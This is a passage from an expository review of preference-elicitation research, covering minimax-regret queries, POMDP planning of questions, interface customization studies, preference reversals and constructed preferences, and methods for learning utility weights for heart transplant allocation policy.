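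Integer-programming software carries out steps 2 and 3 without listing the options. With hand-chosen starting bounds, and on the computers of the time, it needed 63 rivals and 15 seconds for the car problem, and seven rivals and half a second for the house problem. The number of rivals and the computing time both fall steeply as the bounds tighten during an interview.

### Asking about the recommendation and its strongest rival

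If the minimax regret is too high, the system has to ask the user a question. Boutilier and colleagues mainly study bound queries, which ask whether the utility of one group's values is above some number and are phrased as standard gambles. They compare several ways of choosing the next query.

The simplest strategy is to find the unknown number with the widest gap between its bounds and ask about the midpoint. If there are n unknown numbers, and m is the sum of the widest gap in each group, this provably reduces the minimax regret to at most ε after n log₂(m/ε) questions. But with 150 unknowns, halving m can take 150 questions, and many of them will be about combinations that no available product has.

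With the current-solution strategy, the assistant considers only the current recommendation and the rival that gives it the largest regret. It asks about whichever of their group utilities has the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds. An answer that raises a lower bound for the recommended option, or lowers an upper bound for the rival, reduces the regret between the two. The opposite answer leaves that regret unchanged but still shrinks the feasible set.

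The simulations used 45 random users for each problem. In the car-rental problem, which had 150 unknowns, the minimax regret started at about 18% of the best option's utility. The current-solution strategy reduced it to below 2% after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160. For houses, the regret fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. The strategy of halving the widest gap did much worse in the car problem. Computing the exact minimax regret for cars took 83 seconds per question, but the current-solution strategy worked just as well with a five-second limit.

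Even 80 questions are far too many for someone who needs a car for the weekend. Boutilier and colleagues accept that 160 may be a lot for ordinary purchases but consider it reasonable for high-stakes ones. The prenatal program needed fewer than ten questions on average, but it had a prior and only had to choose among a few strategies.

The current-solution strategy is a rule of thumb that can go wrong, as the hotel example shows. In its version for pairwise comparisons, the user compares the recommendation with its strongest rival. Here A and C tie as B's strongest rivals, so the question is either "B or A?" or "B or C?" If the user prefers B, the minimax regret is still 0.157 after the first question and 0.138 after the second. Asking "A or C?" would guarantee 0.073 whatever the answer, but the strategy excludes that question because B, the current recommendation, isn't one of the options.

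Viappiani and Boutilier later proved a result that explains why this question is so good. When the system can recommend a set of options and let the user pick from it, the best set to recommend is also the best set to ask about. This holds under very general conditions, for both the worst-case rule and the expected-utility rule. If the system could offer two hotels, it should offer A and C, because a user who can choose between them never loses more than 0.073, while a user offered any pair that includes B could lose 0.30.

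### What it costs to prove that a decision is good

Wang and Boutilier had already measured how far the guaranteed loss can differ from the actual loss in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003). In their smaller test, a program bids for three goods in separate auctions. It has 27 possible bidding plans, and the user may end up with any of eight combinations of goods. The program asks yes-or-no standard gamble questions about these combinations, as the prenatal program did about pregnancies, and chooses both the outcome and the probability for each question.

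They tried three ways of scoring a question. The first judged a question by its less helpful answer, in keeping with the worst-case rule, but it did badly. It always stalled within five questions, with an average guarantee of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, because every question had at least one answer that would leave the minimax regret unchanged. The second took a plain average over the two answers. It could stall too, because it sometimes favoured a question with one very helpful answer that the user could not possibly give. The third weighted each answer by its probability, with all utilities equally likely, and solved both problems.

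With this last rule, the average guarantee fell below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 within 40. The actual loss was already below 0.1 after five questions and close to zero after 20. A system that requires a guarantee of 0.1 may therefore ask about 15 extra questions mainly to prove that its recommendation was good.

### Questions about a few attributes at a time

Bound queries about groups have a flaw that the 2006 experiments did not account for. When groups overlap, the utility of a single group is not well defined. Suppose one group contains the yard and the pool, and another contains the yard and the fence. If we add 5 to every value that involves a large yard in one group and subtract 5 from every such value in the other, the total utility of every house stays the same. The question "how good is a large yard with a pool?" therefore has no definite answer, so a bound on the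 answer is meaningless.

Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, fix this by holding some attributes constant. A local query asks the user to compare two combinations within one group, while every attribute that shares a group with them stays at a reference level. The system might ask, "Assuming there is a standard fence, would you rather have a large yard without a pool or a small yard with one, everything else being equal?" Such questions suit users because, according to research they cite, people can meaningfully compare options on only five or six attributes at a time. The system also needs to ask some questions about complete options, called anchor queries, to learn how much each group matters relative to the others.

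The tests used the car-rental problem and a catalogue of 186 apartments with eight attributes, each with 20 simulated users. For cars, most strategies reduced the minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, including some that asked only local questions. Local comparisons alone worked well for about ten questions and then fell behind, because they never show how much better one combination is than another. Only strategies with anchor queries reduced the regret to zero.

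Users may also care about a feature that the catalogue doesn't list. A parent who wants a "safe" car may be thinking of child restraints, while a fan of fast driving may be thinking of brakes. In Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani's *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* (2010), the system treats "safe" as an unknown rule about catalogue attributes, and any car that satisfies the rule gets a bonus to its utility. The system can ask whether the user would call a particular car safe, and it computes maximum regret over the possible definitions and weights. It doesn't need to learn the whole definition. For example, if safety requires side airbags and no car in the user's price range has them, the rest of the definition can't change the recommendation.

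### UTPref: students looking for an apartment

Earlier work in this line used simulated users who never made mistakes. *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2010) tested the approach with forty people, using UTPref, a program that helps students find rental accommodation. UTPref builds a partial GAI model of the user's preferences from their answers and recommends the apartment with the smallest maximum regret. The study examined whether participants found the best apartment or one close to it, whether they understood and accepted this worst-case rule, and whether the carefully defined GAI queries measured preferences more accurately.

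Boutilier's 2009 slides, prepared while the study was still under review, summarise its findings in words. Participants found minimax regret comprehensible and reasonably intuitive, although they accepted some types of question more readily than others. The system reached near-optimal decisions with much less time and effort than participants needed to search a small database themselves, and they were very satisfied with the process. These findings are encouraging but weaker evidence than the simulations, because a real person has no stored utility function from which to calculate the loss. A small database is also easier to search by hand, so the system's advantage could be larger with thousands of listings.

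In the slides, Boutilier says that additive models were unrealistic, as the GAI work had assumed, but he calls the machinery for sound elicitation of GAI models "overkill". If he is right, the reference levels and anchor queries fix a flaw that matters more in theory than in practice for a student choosing an apartment.

### Guarantee or average

Boutilier and colleagues defend the worst-case rule on practical grounds. A good prior over the utility functions of a wide range of users is hard to construct, and updating it usually requires approximations. Bounds are easier to obtain and to compute with. Boutilier and colleagues also argue that a recommendation that is good on average does not help a user for whom it is bad. Companies that used automated elicitation to buy goods had complained about this risk. They did not want to "leave money on the table", however small the chance, and wanted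 a limit on how much they could be losing.

The prenatal results support the argument, because a program with a maximum-regret threshold of 0.1 could not have stopped while one woman still stood to lose 0.28. The guarantee also doesn't depend on who the user is, since maximum regret is at least as large as the expected loss under every prior on the feasible set.

Limiting the worst case can lower average utility, though. Suppose 95% of a hotel site's users have w = 0.9 and the other 5% have w = 0. Hotel A has an average utility of about 0.80 for them and hotel B only 0.60, but a system that uses only the range of possible w, from 0 to 1, will book B. It gives up 0.20 of average utility to protect the 5% of users with w = 0. Boutilier and colleagues answer that a few questions reduce the maximum regret so much that the pessimism hardly matters. Their argument is good if the user keeps answering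 until the regret is low, but weak if the user gives up after two questions.

Another objection is that minimax regret can reverse its ranking of two options when a third is added. If the system must choose between hotels A and B and knows that w is at least 0.1, their maximum regrets are 0.33 and 0.30, so it books B. Suppose hotel D then becomes available, which is perfectly quiet but very far away, with scores of 1 and 0. D could beat B by 0.40 but A by only 0.10, so B's maximum regret rises to 0.40 and the system switches to A, even though it has learned nothing new about the user and doesn't recommend D. Ranking options by expected utility can't produce such a reversal.

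Wrong answers are probably the biggest problem for an assistant that talks to ordinary people. Boutilier and colleagues designed their strategies so that no answer can contradict an earlier one. This avoids wasted questions, but it also prevents the system from ever detecting a wrong answer. After the accidental tap in the hotel example, it would report a maximum regret of zero for hotel B, although the user's actual loss was 0.14. Bound queries also share the weakness of the prenatal program's gambles. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, argues that people's systematic departures from expected utility theory can undermine the standard elicitation process.

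Wang and Boutilier combine the two rules, using probabilities only to choose questions and minimax regret to choose the decision. A bad prior can then lead to wasted questions, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee. In a test with 20 flights from Toronto to San Francisco, they drew users from a narrow distribution and gave the program a rough approximation of it. The actual loss reached zero within four questions in every run. Combining the rules seems better when someone has a rough prior and needs a guarantee. Wrong answers remain a problem because the method still treats every answer as a hard constraint.

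### Housing and logic puzzles in 2026

Recent work has moved towards methods that tolerate errors but give up the guarantee. Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, return to UTPref's problem, using rental listings from two large European cities. Like UTPref, their system learns from pairwise comparisons, but it keeps a probability distribution over the user's utility function. A neural network first compresses each apartment's features into a shorter description, so there is less to learn. The prior comes from an interview that a large language model conducts with the user. This weakens the old argument that priors are too hard to obtain, though a prior based on what people say about themselves could still be wrong in ways that would not affect a worst-case rule.

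Research on products with billions of configurations has continued under the name constructive preference elicitation, in which the system builds the options it shows from their components. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (AAAI 2026) applies this method to explanations. A program that explains a Sudoku can usually justify its next digit in many ways, using different clues and rules, and people differ in which they find easiest to follow. The program shows two candidate steps, asks which is better, and learns weights for features of the steps.

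The program learns with a perceptron, a simple rule that moves the weights towards the features of the preferred step and away from those of the other. No answer excludes a set of weights, so later answers can correct a mistake, but the program can't calculate how far its choice might be from the best one. The study found that the standard method often presented two very similar explanations. The study's method, MACHOP, only compares two steps if neither is better on every feature, and it deliberately varies the comparisons. It produced better explanations than the standard method in tests with simulated and real users.

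## Software interfaces: the cost of asking and the need to experience the options

Software that adapts to its user makes many small decisions, such as whether to suggest a font or replace a menu with a slider. A good decision may save only a few clicks, so even one question can be more of a burden to the user than it is worth. The prenatal program had a threshold for stopping but did not account for the burden of each question. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier includes that burden in the calculation and plans several questions ahead.

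### Asking as a planning problem

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model for choosing a series of actions when the relevant facts can only be observed indirectly. In Boutilier's version, the hidden fact is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout the conversation. At each step, the system can either query the user or make a final decision, which ends the process. Each query q has a cost c(q), which can include the user's time and mental effort, and the answer has a known probability of being wrong. The reward for the final decision is its expected utility for this user.

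Let P be the system's current probability distribution over the user's utility functions. The best decision the system could make now is worth

max over d of EU(d, P),

and the best query it could ask is worth

max over q of [−c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r | q, P) V(P_r)].

The sum runs over the possible answers r, P_r is the posterior after answer r, and the discount factor γ makes a delayed decision worth slightly less. V(P) is the larger of the value of deciding and the value of asking. The value of a query itself contains V, so it includes the benefit of any later questions that the answer makes useful. The system stops asking when deciding is worth at least as much as asking, so it doesn't need a separate stopping threshold.

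Boutilier's example of why this matters has seven outcomes, six of which form a ring. The system knows that the user likes two neighbouring outcomes on the ring (with an average utility of 0.95) and dislikes the other four (0.05), but not which two the user likes. All six pairs are equally likely. Six of the available decisions each give a 50% chance of each of two neighbouring outcomes, and the seventh guarantees a safe outcome worth 0.75.

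Before any questions, each risky decision has an expected utility of only 0.35. Suppose the system asks about outcome 1 and the user likes it. Their other favourite must be outcome 2 or outcome 6, so the best risky decision has a 50% chance of being exactly right (0.95) and a 50% chance of being half right (0.50). Its expected utility is 0.725, still below the safe option's 0.75. If the user dislikes outcome 1, the best risky decision has an expected utility of only 0.50. The safe option remains the best choice after either answer, so the question has no value on its own, and neither does any other first question. A system that calculates the value of information one step ahead, as the prenatal program did, will choose the safe option without asking anything.

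If the user likes outcome 1, a second question, about outcome 2, identifies the pair and raises the expected utility to 0.95. If they dislike outcome 1, two more questions are enough to identify the pair. With error-free answers and Boutilier's cost of 0.02 per question, the plan has an expected utility of about 0.90 after costs. If each question cost more than 0.075, the system should choose the safe option immediately.

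### Why the plan is hard to compute

Most methods for solving POMDPs assume a finite number of hidden states. Here, the hidden state is a list of utilities that can each take any value from 0 to 1, and a standard gamble can use any probability. The value of a query also becomes a more complicated function with every step of planning. For a uniform distribution, it is a polynomial of degree 2t when t steps remain.

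Boutilier represents the system's beliefs as a mixture of uniform distributions, each with a lower and upper bound for every outcome's utility. An answer to a standard gamble splits each distribution in two at the gamble's probability and gives more weight to the part consistent with the answer. The resulting distributions are still uniform, but their number can double with each question, so the program drops those with very little weight.

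The program then approximates the value of each type of query with a quadratic function of the bounds and the gamble's probability. It learns this function before anyone uses the program. It draws random beliefs and queries, uses its current estimates to calculate each query's value, and adjusts the function towards the result. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main stage of training took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. Choosing an action during a conversation took a few hundredths of a second.

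The program values a query under a mixture of distributions by averaging the query's values under each one. This average is only an upper limit, because it assumes that the system will find out which distribution describes the user, though Boutilier presents it as exact. In the ring example, the best decision is obvious under each distribution, so the average gives any question a value of 0.93, even a useless one. This may partly explain why the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, which Boutilier attributes to the rough quadratic functions.

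The published tests mostly measure whether the program's value estimates are consistent from one step to the next, and the average discrepancy in the four-outcome problem was about 2.5%. The tests don't show how much planning ahead would improve users' decisions compared with one-step planning. The ring example proves that planning ahead can help, but not that it often does.

### Letting people try the interface before they answer

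The POMDP treats a wrong answer as a random error. With a new interface, people may also give wrong answers because they don't know what using it would be like. *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (Hui and Boutilier, 2008) compares letting people use an interface with asking them to imagine it.

Researchers have studied a toolbar for PowerPoint that guesses how the user wants to highlight a phrase. Each icon applies a combination of font settings, such as bold, red and italic. A correct guess saves several clicks, but a wrong one wastes time, and a long toolbar takes longer to scan. To decide when to show the toolbar, the assistant has to weigh the probability of a correct guess against the harm of a wrong one, so it needs to know how strongly the user prefers one outcome to another.

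Hui and Boutilier described 18 outcomes by three attributes: the number of steps the best icon saved (0, 2 or 4), the number of icons in the toolbar (1, 5 or 10), and the user's need for help (low or high). The best outcome was a single icon that saved four steps for a user who needed little help, and the worst was ten icons that saved no steps for a user who needed a lot. They created a high need for help by restricting the colours to seven shades of red and the fonts to four similar ones, which made the right style hard to find by hand.

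Each query was a yes-or-no standard gamble about one of these outcomes. Before answering, participants in the experiential condition completed ten highlighting tasks with the fixed toolbar and ten with the lottery. If the lottery's probability was 0.7, the best toolbar appeared in seven of the ten tasks and the worst in three, in random order. Each query halved the range of possible utilities for the outcome, until the range was no wider than 0.1.

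| Condition | How participants answered | Participants | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Imagined using both options, with the help of screenshots | 13 | 30 minutes |
| Experiential | Used both options before every answer | 8 | 2 hours |
| Primed | Practised with the toolbar, then imagined the options | 9 | 30 minutes |
| Primed+ | Practised, used the options in the first five queries, then imagined the rest | 8 | 60 minutes |

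Participants who used the toolbar generally valued its help more than those who only imagined it. Hui and Boutilier think that people who only imagine repeating the task underestimate the value of the help. An exception was a toolbar with ten icons, one of them perfect, for a user who needed a lot of help. People liked it less after using it, perhaps because they hadn't expected the right icon to be so hard to find among similar ones.

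The short practice session in the primed condition generally lowered the utilities below those in the conceptual condition, probably because participants noticed the effort of searching the toolbar before they had used it enough to appreciate the savings. The five experiential queries in the primed+ condition brought the utilities closer to those in the full experiential condition in half the time. A little experience can therefore be misleading if an interface's drawbacks are obvious before its benefits.

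The evidence is suggestive at best. A joint test of all the outcomes found a significant difference between the conceptual and experiential conditions (p < 0.01), but it required estimating how 18 utilities vary together using data from only 21 people. When Hui and Boutilier tested the outcomes separately, only one differed significantly, which is about what chance would produce in 18 tests. They acknowledge that the experiment can't show that the experiential answers were closer to people's true preferences.

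The experiential method is far too slow for someone who just wants to finish a slide. Hui and Boutilier intended it for pre-release research that would identify a few typical kinds of user. The assistant would then infer a new user's kind from their behaviour.

### ARNAULD: learning from critiques of a layout

In *Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization*, Gajos and Weld (2005) rejected gambles as a way to learn users' preferences, because they didn't believe that people could give coherent answers about probability distributions over interfaces. Their program, ARNAULD, shows users complete layouts or parts of them. It sets the weights for SUPPLE, a program that generates an interface for a particular device by minimising a weighted sum of more than 40 factors, such as whether a control is a slider or how much an image has shrunk.

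ARNAULD learns some of these weights without asking. If a user right-clicks a volume menu and replaces it with a slider, ARNAULD records that the slider has a lower cost. Such a critique takes no extra effort, because the user wanted to make the change anyway. However, a larger control can force SUPPLE to split the rest of the interface into tabs. ARNAULD then also asks whether the whole layout is better than before, so that it doesn't treat a preference for sliders as a willingness to accept tabs.

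When critiques don't provide enough information, ARNAULD asks the user to compare two versions of one control. It looks for a control where SUPPLE's choice seems worse than an alternative, or only slightly better, according to the current weights. When the choice seems worse, SUPPLE has usually passed over a better control to improve the rest of the layout, so the question tests whether the user would accept that tradeoff. Gajos and Weld considered a full value-of-information calculation too slow because it would have to predict how every possible answer would change future interfaces.

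Each answer that layout o is better than layout o′ becomes a constraint that can bend:

cost(o′) − cost(o) ≥ m − ξ.

All the answers share the margin m, but each has its own nonnegative slack ξ. ARNAULD chooses the weights that maximize m minus a penalty for the total slack. A mistaken answer can therefore have a large slack without ruling out the true weights. Linear programming solved this problem in 40 to 200 milliseconds, whereas a Bayesian method took about 40 seconds to reach similar accuracy for 40 weights.

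With simulated users, ARNAULD produced nearly ideal interfaces after about 25 questions, even when 10% of the answers were wrong. Gajos and Weld also observed four experienced programmers use it, and all four found good weights within 10 to 15 minutes. Two of them, both experienced contributors to SUPPLE, had first set the weights by hand, which took 20 to 40 minutes. Their answers to ARNAULD's questions then contradicted those weights 26% of the time for one and 22% for the other. Four programmers are too few to show how well ARNAULD would work for ordinary users.

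Comparing layouts is much faster than trying them out, but a layout that looks good may be annoying after a week of use. Hui and Boutilier's conceptual condition has the same weakness. Critiques are better evidence here because they come from people already using the interface. ARNAULD's comparisons also never involve chance, so they don't test whether its costs would predict a user's choice between a helpful toolbar that is sometimes wrong and no toolbar at all.

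### When the question shapes the preference

The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar. So far, this report has assumed instead that the user already has a utility function and that the right question will reveal it. If Slovic is right, two questions that are equivalent under utility theory can produce different preferences.

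*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) demonstrated this in a Las Vegas casino with people playing for their own money. Players first chose between two bets with the same expected value. One offered a high probability of a small win, such as an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a low probability of a large win, such as a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Later, the players saw each bet on its own and stated the lowest price at which they would sell it. Under the rules, their best strategy was to state their true price.

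The table covers 484 pairs of favourable bets, from 53 games played by 44 people.

| | Set a higher price on the likely win | Set a higher price on the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likely win | 44 | 185 |
| Chose the long shot | 25 | 230 |

Players set a higher price on the long shot in 81% of the cases where they chose the likely win, but made the opposite reversal in only 10% of the cases where they chose the long shot. Random mistakes don't explain such a lopsided pattern well. A choice between two bets gives people no amount to start from. When people set a price, however, Lichtenstein and Slovic think they start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough to allow for the low probability of winning.

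Economists repeated the experiment with stronger incentives and many other changes, and the reversals persisted. According to Slovic, two later studies eliminated them in markets with repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which a person has when choosing a toolbar.

Reversals are a problem for every method described so far. If a system treats answers as hard constraints, there may be no utility function that satisfies both a person's choice and the price they state. A model with response noise can accommodate the contradiction, but it assumes that errors are random. When the form of a question pushes most answers in the same direction, asking more questions of that form makes the system more confident in the wrong utilities. Answers can also be consistent without being accurate. Anchoring can distort the first price that people put on a product, and Ariely,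 Loewenstein and Prelec found in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that their later prices are consistent with the first, so a system would learn an orderly set of preferences with an arbitrary starting point.

### Experienced and considered preferences

One reply is to define utility by something more stable than a person's first answer, such as how good an option is to experience. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this experienced utility and distinguish it from decision utility, the weight that people give to outcomes when they choose. On this definition, people who overestimate or underestimate a toolbar before using it are wrong about its actual utility, and Hui and Boutilier's method is a reasonable way to correct the mistake.

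But people can remember an experience differently from how it felt at the time. Kahneman and colleagues describe a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before, and this group remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant. In these studies, people's memories depended mainly on the worst moment and the end, and hardly at all on the duration. Hui and Boutilier's participants also judged each option after using it, so their answers may have depended on whether the last few tasks happened to include the good toolbar or the bad one.

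Experience doesn't always produce a stable preference. Ariely and colleagues found that anchoring did not decrease as people gained experience with the product. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, they report that some people can't tell whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it. Kahneman and colleagues add that experienced utility is the right standard only if someone has first judged that the quality of the experience is what matters. For example, a user who wants to learn PowerPoint's commands may reasonably refuse a toolbar that would make the work more pleasant.

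Another option is to define utility by what people would choose after careful thought. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, accept that people construct their preferences and propose a "building code" to help them do it well. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a test of such a procedure with two managers of oyster habitats. After training, the managers no longer seemed to give too much weight to the most prominent attribute, a common bias when people choose between options.

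Reflection removes some reversals. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports an experiment in which 14 students gave each choice and price three times and were encouraged to reconsider. Most still reversed some preferences. The experimenters interviewed 11 of them and pressed them to be consistent. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after learning how someone could exploit the inconsistency. That person could sell them the long shot at their own price, swap it for the bet they preferred, buy that bet back for less, and start again. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

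The nine students who gave way could have become consistent by changing either their choices or their prices, and utility theory doesn't determine which they should have changed. Two equally careful procedures could therefore lead the same person to different utility functions and different recommendations. The resulting preferences may not last either. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that the preference changes people undergo while making a decision had disappeared a week later, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. A user could choose a layout after careful thought and no longer have the preferences behind that choice when they start using it.

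## Heart transplant policy: how many comparisons it takes to learn a whole utility function

An assistant that chooses a toolbar needs to know only enough about the user to pick a good one. Other systems need the whole utility function, because the available options will keep changing after the questions end. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues present an algorithm for such a case, which learns how a person weighs six outcomes of the US system for allocating donor hearts. The combinations of outcomes that a policy can achieve change with the patients, the supply of donors and medical practice. A low maximum regret among today's policies therefore does not guarantee low regret among next year's, but accurate weights can rank any set of policies.

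### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

Earlier studies of organ allocation usually asked people to choose between patients, as the kidney study did, or between attributes of patients. The US lung policy, for example, ranks patients by a weighted sum of attributes. To help set the weights, members of the public said which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, should matter more if everything else was equal.

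Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends. Giving hearts to the sickest patients prevents deaths on the waiting list, but some of those patients will live only a short time after the operation. Someone who is comparing two patients can't see how thousands of similar choices add up. The researchers therefore ask people what they want the whole system to achieve, and leave it to an optimisation program to find the rule that achieves it. One of their questions looked like this:

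| Outcome | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Average life years gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| One-year survival of waiting patients who get no transplant | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% |
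| Average distance a heart travels | 854 miles | 805 miles |

The participant chooses A, B or "too close to call". The screen also translates the percentages into numbers of people, showing that option B would mean 692 fewer deaths a year.

Questions about outcomes also miss some moral views. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, point out that some people think a patient's past misbehaviour should affect who gets a kidney. Participants can't express that view through any of the six outcomes, nor can they say that a rule is unfair whatever its results.

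### How many answers the task requires

The weakest reasonable assumption about these preferences is that utility functions are monotone, meaning that getting more of a good outcome never makes anyone worse off. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that this assumption is too weak to make learning feasible when there are many outcomes.

The proof uses profiles in which half of the outcomes have the same good value and the other half have a value of zero. No such profile is at least as good as another on every outcome, so monotonicity allows a person to find each one acceptable or unacceptable regardless of the others. To satisfy two people, a system must find a profile that is on both of their lists of acceptable ones. A standard theorem shows that in the worst case this takes a number of bits proportional to the number of profiles, which grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Ten outcomes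 give 252 such profiles and twenty give 184,756, while a comparison with three possible answers supplies at most 1.6 bits.

With six outcomes, however, there are only 20 such profiles. The theorem is a good reason to avoid arbitrary utility functions in large problems, but it doesn't show that a heart transplant survey has to use a linear one. It also concerns exact optimisation with worst-case preferences. A model that allowed a few interactions between outcomes might still require a practical number of comparisons.

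For linear utilities, Zilberstein and colleagues prove a much lower bound by counting. Let d be the number of outcomes and ε the largest acceptable error in the estimated utility of any profile. It is possible to choose at least c(1/ε)^(d−1) sets of weights, for some constant c, that are so far apart that no single estimate is accurate enough for two of them. Each set must therefore lead to a different sequence of answers. Since Q questions with three possible answers produce at most 3^Q sequences,

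3^Q ≥ c(1/ε)^(d−1).

The number of questions must therefore grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). For six outcomes and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 5 × log₃ 20, or 14 questions, if we ignore the constant. Halving the error adds only about three more. In principle, an assistant can learn a linear utility function precisely from few questions, provided that every answer is correct.

### Cutting planes

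The algorithm's first phase uses cutting planes. It starts with every set of non-negative weights that sum to 1, and each answer cuts away part of this region. To choose a question, the algorithm finds the region's analytic centre, the point that maximises the product of its margins from all the constraints. It then makes up two profiles that would tie if the person's weights were at this centre. The profiles differ along the direction in which the weights are most uncertain, so either answer should remove a large part of the region. With only one unknown weight, this would be close to a binary search.

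Marketing researchers were already choosing questions by the analytic centre in 2004, according to Wei and colleagues. They also describe a 2013 version by Bertsimas and O'Hair that allows a limited number of inconsistent answers. Zilberstein and colleagues deal with errors by placing each cut slightly beyond the tie, so that an answer that contradicts the person's true weights by no more than 0.01 in utility can't exclude those weights. The answer "too close to call" cuts the region from both sides and leaves a thin slice.

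This method usually shrinks the region quickly, but Zilberstein and colleagues can't say in advance how many questions it will need. It can also stall when they require high accuracy. They wanted a guarantee before questioning real people, so they added a sieving phase.

### Sieving

Sieving works with a list of possible outcome profiles instead of a region of weights. The algorithm scales all the profiles so that the squares of their six numbers add up to 1. Among such profiles, a person's favourite is the one whose numbers are proportional to their weights, so finding it reveals the weights. For example, if someone cares twice as much about life years as about survival on the waiting list, their favourite profile's number for life years will be twice its number for waiting-list survival.

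The list contains millions of profiles, so the algorithm needs to eliminate most of them without asking about them. It draws a small random sample and has the person sort it through pairwise comparisons. It then removes every profile that must be, given that order, no better than the sample's favourite. If the person's utility is linear, sorting the sample can settle a huge number of other comparisons. For example, a hotel user who won't give up 0.2 of closeness for 0.1 more quiet won't give up 0.4 of closeness for 0.2 more quiet either.

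The method comes from *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025), by Cohen-Addad and colleagues. They prove that each round eliminates at least half of the remaining options on average. For problems such as choosing the best combination of n items with unknown weights, the number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than n². This is true even when the computation itself would take exponential time. Zilberstein and colleagues show that learning d weights with sieving takes an expected number of questions on the order of at most

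d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)).

This is well above the lower bound, but unlike the cutting-plane method, it comes with a limit that is known beforehand.

The combined algorithm asks up to 30 cutting-plane questions and stops if the remaining region is small enough. Otherwise it removes every profile that can't beat the current favourite under any weights still in the region, then starts sieving. It also uses the earlier cuts as extra evidence in each round of sieving. These additions can remove more profiles but never require more questions, so the limit for the combined method is the sieving limit plus 30.

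### Performance in simulations

Zilberstein and colleagues compared the methods on 20 random sets of six weights at each level of accuracy, with a limit of 250 questions. Random questions never reached the required accuracy. Sieving alone needed more than 100 questions at the stricter levels, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. The combined method needed fewer questions than either of these or a version of minimax regret, which chooses questions to limit the largest possible loss.

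Its closest rival was attribute-wise binary search, which needed about the same number of questions. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) designed this method in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* to use close to the theoretical minimum number of questions. It narrows the unknown weights one at a time. For each one, it constructs two options that would tie if the weight were near the middle of its remaining range, keeps the part of the range consistent with the answer, and repeats until the range is small enough. The number of questions grows in proportion to d log(√d/ε).

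Ge and colleagues also prove that a system that can't choose its questions may never learn the weights, even from unlimited error-free answers. For example, if one option in every pair is better on all attributes, everyone will give the same answers, whatever their weights. A system that can construct its own pairs avoids this problem.

Binary search can't recover from a wrong answer. Ge and colleagues propose asking each question many times and using the majority answer. The number of repetitions grows with 1/(p − ½)², where p is the probability of a correct answer when the weights are only just outside the permitted error. If p is 0.6, this factor is 100. It's hard to imagine anyone answering the same question that often, and people who remember their last answer would just repeat it.

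Zilberstein and colleagues tested robustness by adding a random error of up to δ to the difference in utility between the two options. Attribute-wise binary search deteriorated the most as δ increased, and the combined method had 30% less error, which was the main reason they chose it for the study with real people. Its error could still approach 0.35 at δ = 0.1, seven times the target of 0.05. The simulated mistakes were mild because a simulated person could never choose an option that was worse by more than δ, whereas a real person can do more damage by accidentally tapping a clearly worse option.

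Sieving's inferences can multiply errors in the answers they rely on. In the hotel example, the conclusion about 0.4 of closeness doubles any error in the answer about 0.2. The algorithm therefore rejects an inference if the multipliers on the answers behind it add up to more than four. This restricts how much errors can grow but may leave more profiles on the list, so the proven limit on the number of questions is no longer guaranteed to apply.

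### Questions that are too close to answer

Robotics researchers use a similar method of cutting away possibilities to learn how people want machines to move. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had people compare pairs of trajectories for a simulated car, and picked each pair to remove as much volume as they could from the distribution of possible weights. This learned faster than methods that didn't choose their questions. However, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that comparing two identical trajectories maximises the expected volume removed. For two options, that volume is 1 − (p₁² + p₂²), where p₁ and p₂ are the robot's predicted probabilities for the two answers. It is highest when the prediction is 50:50, whether because the person's preference is still uncertain or because the person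 will have to guess. A robot learning someone's preferred speed between 0 and 10 metres per second might therefore ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

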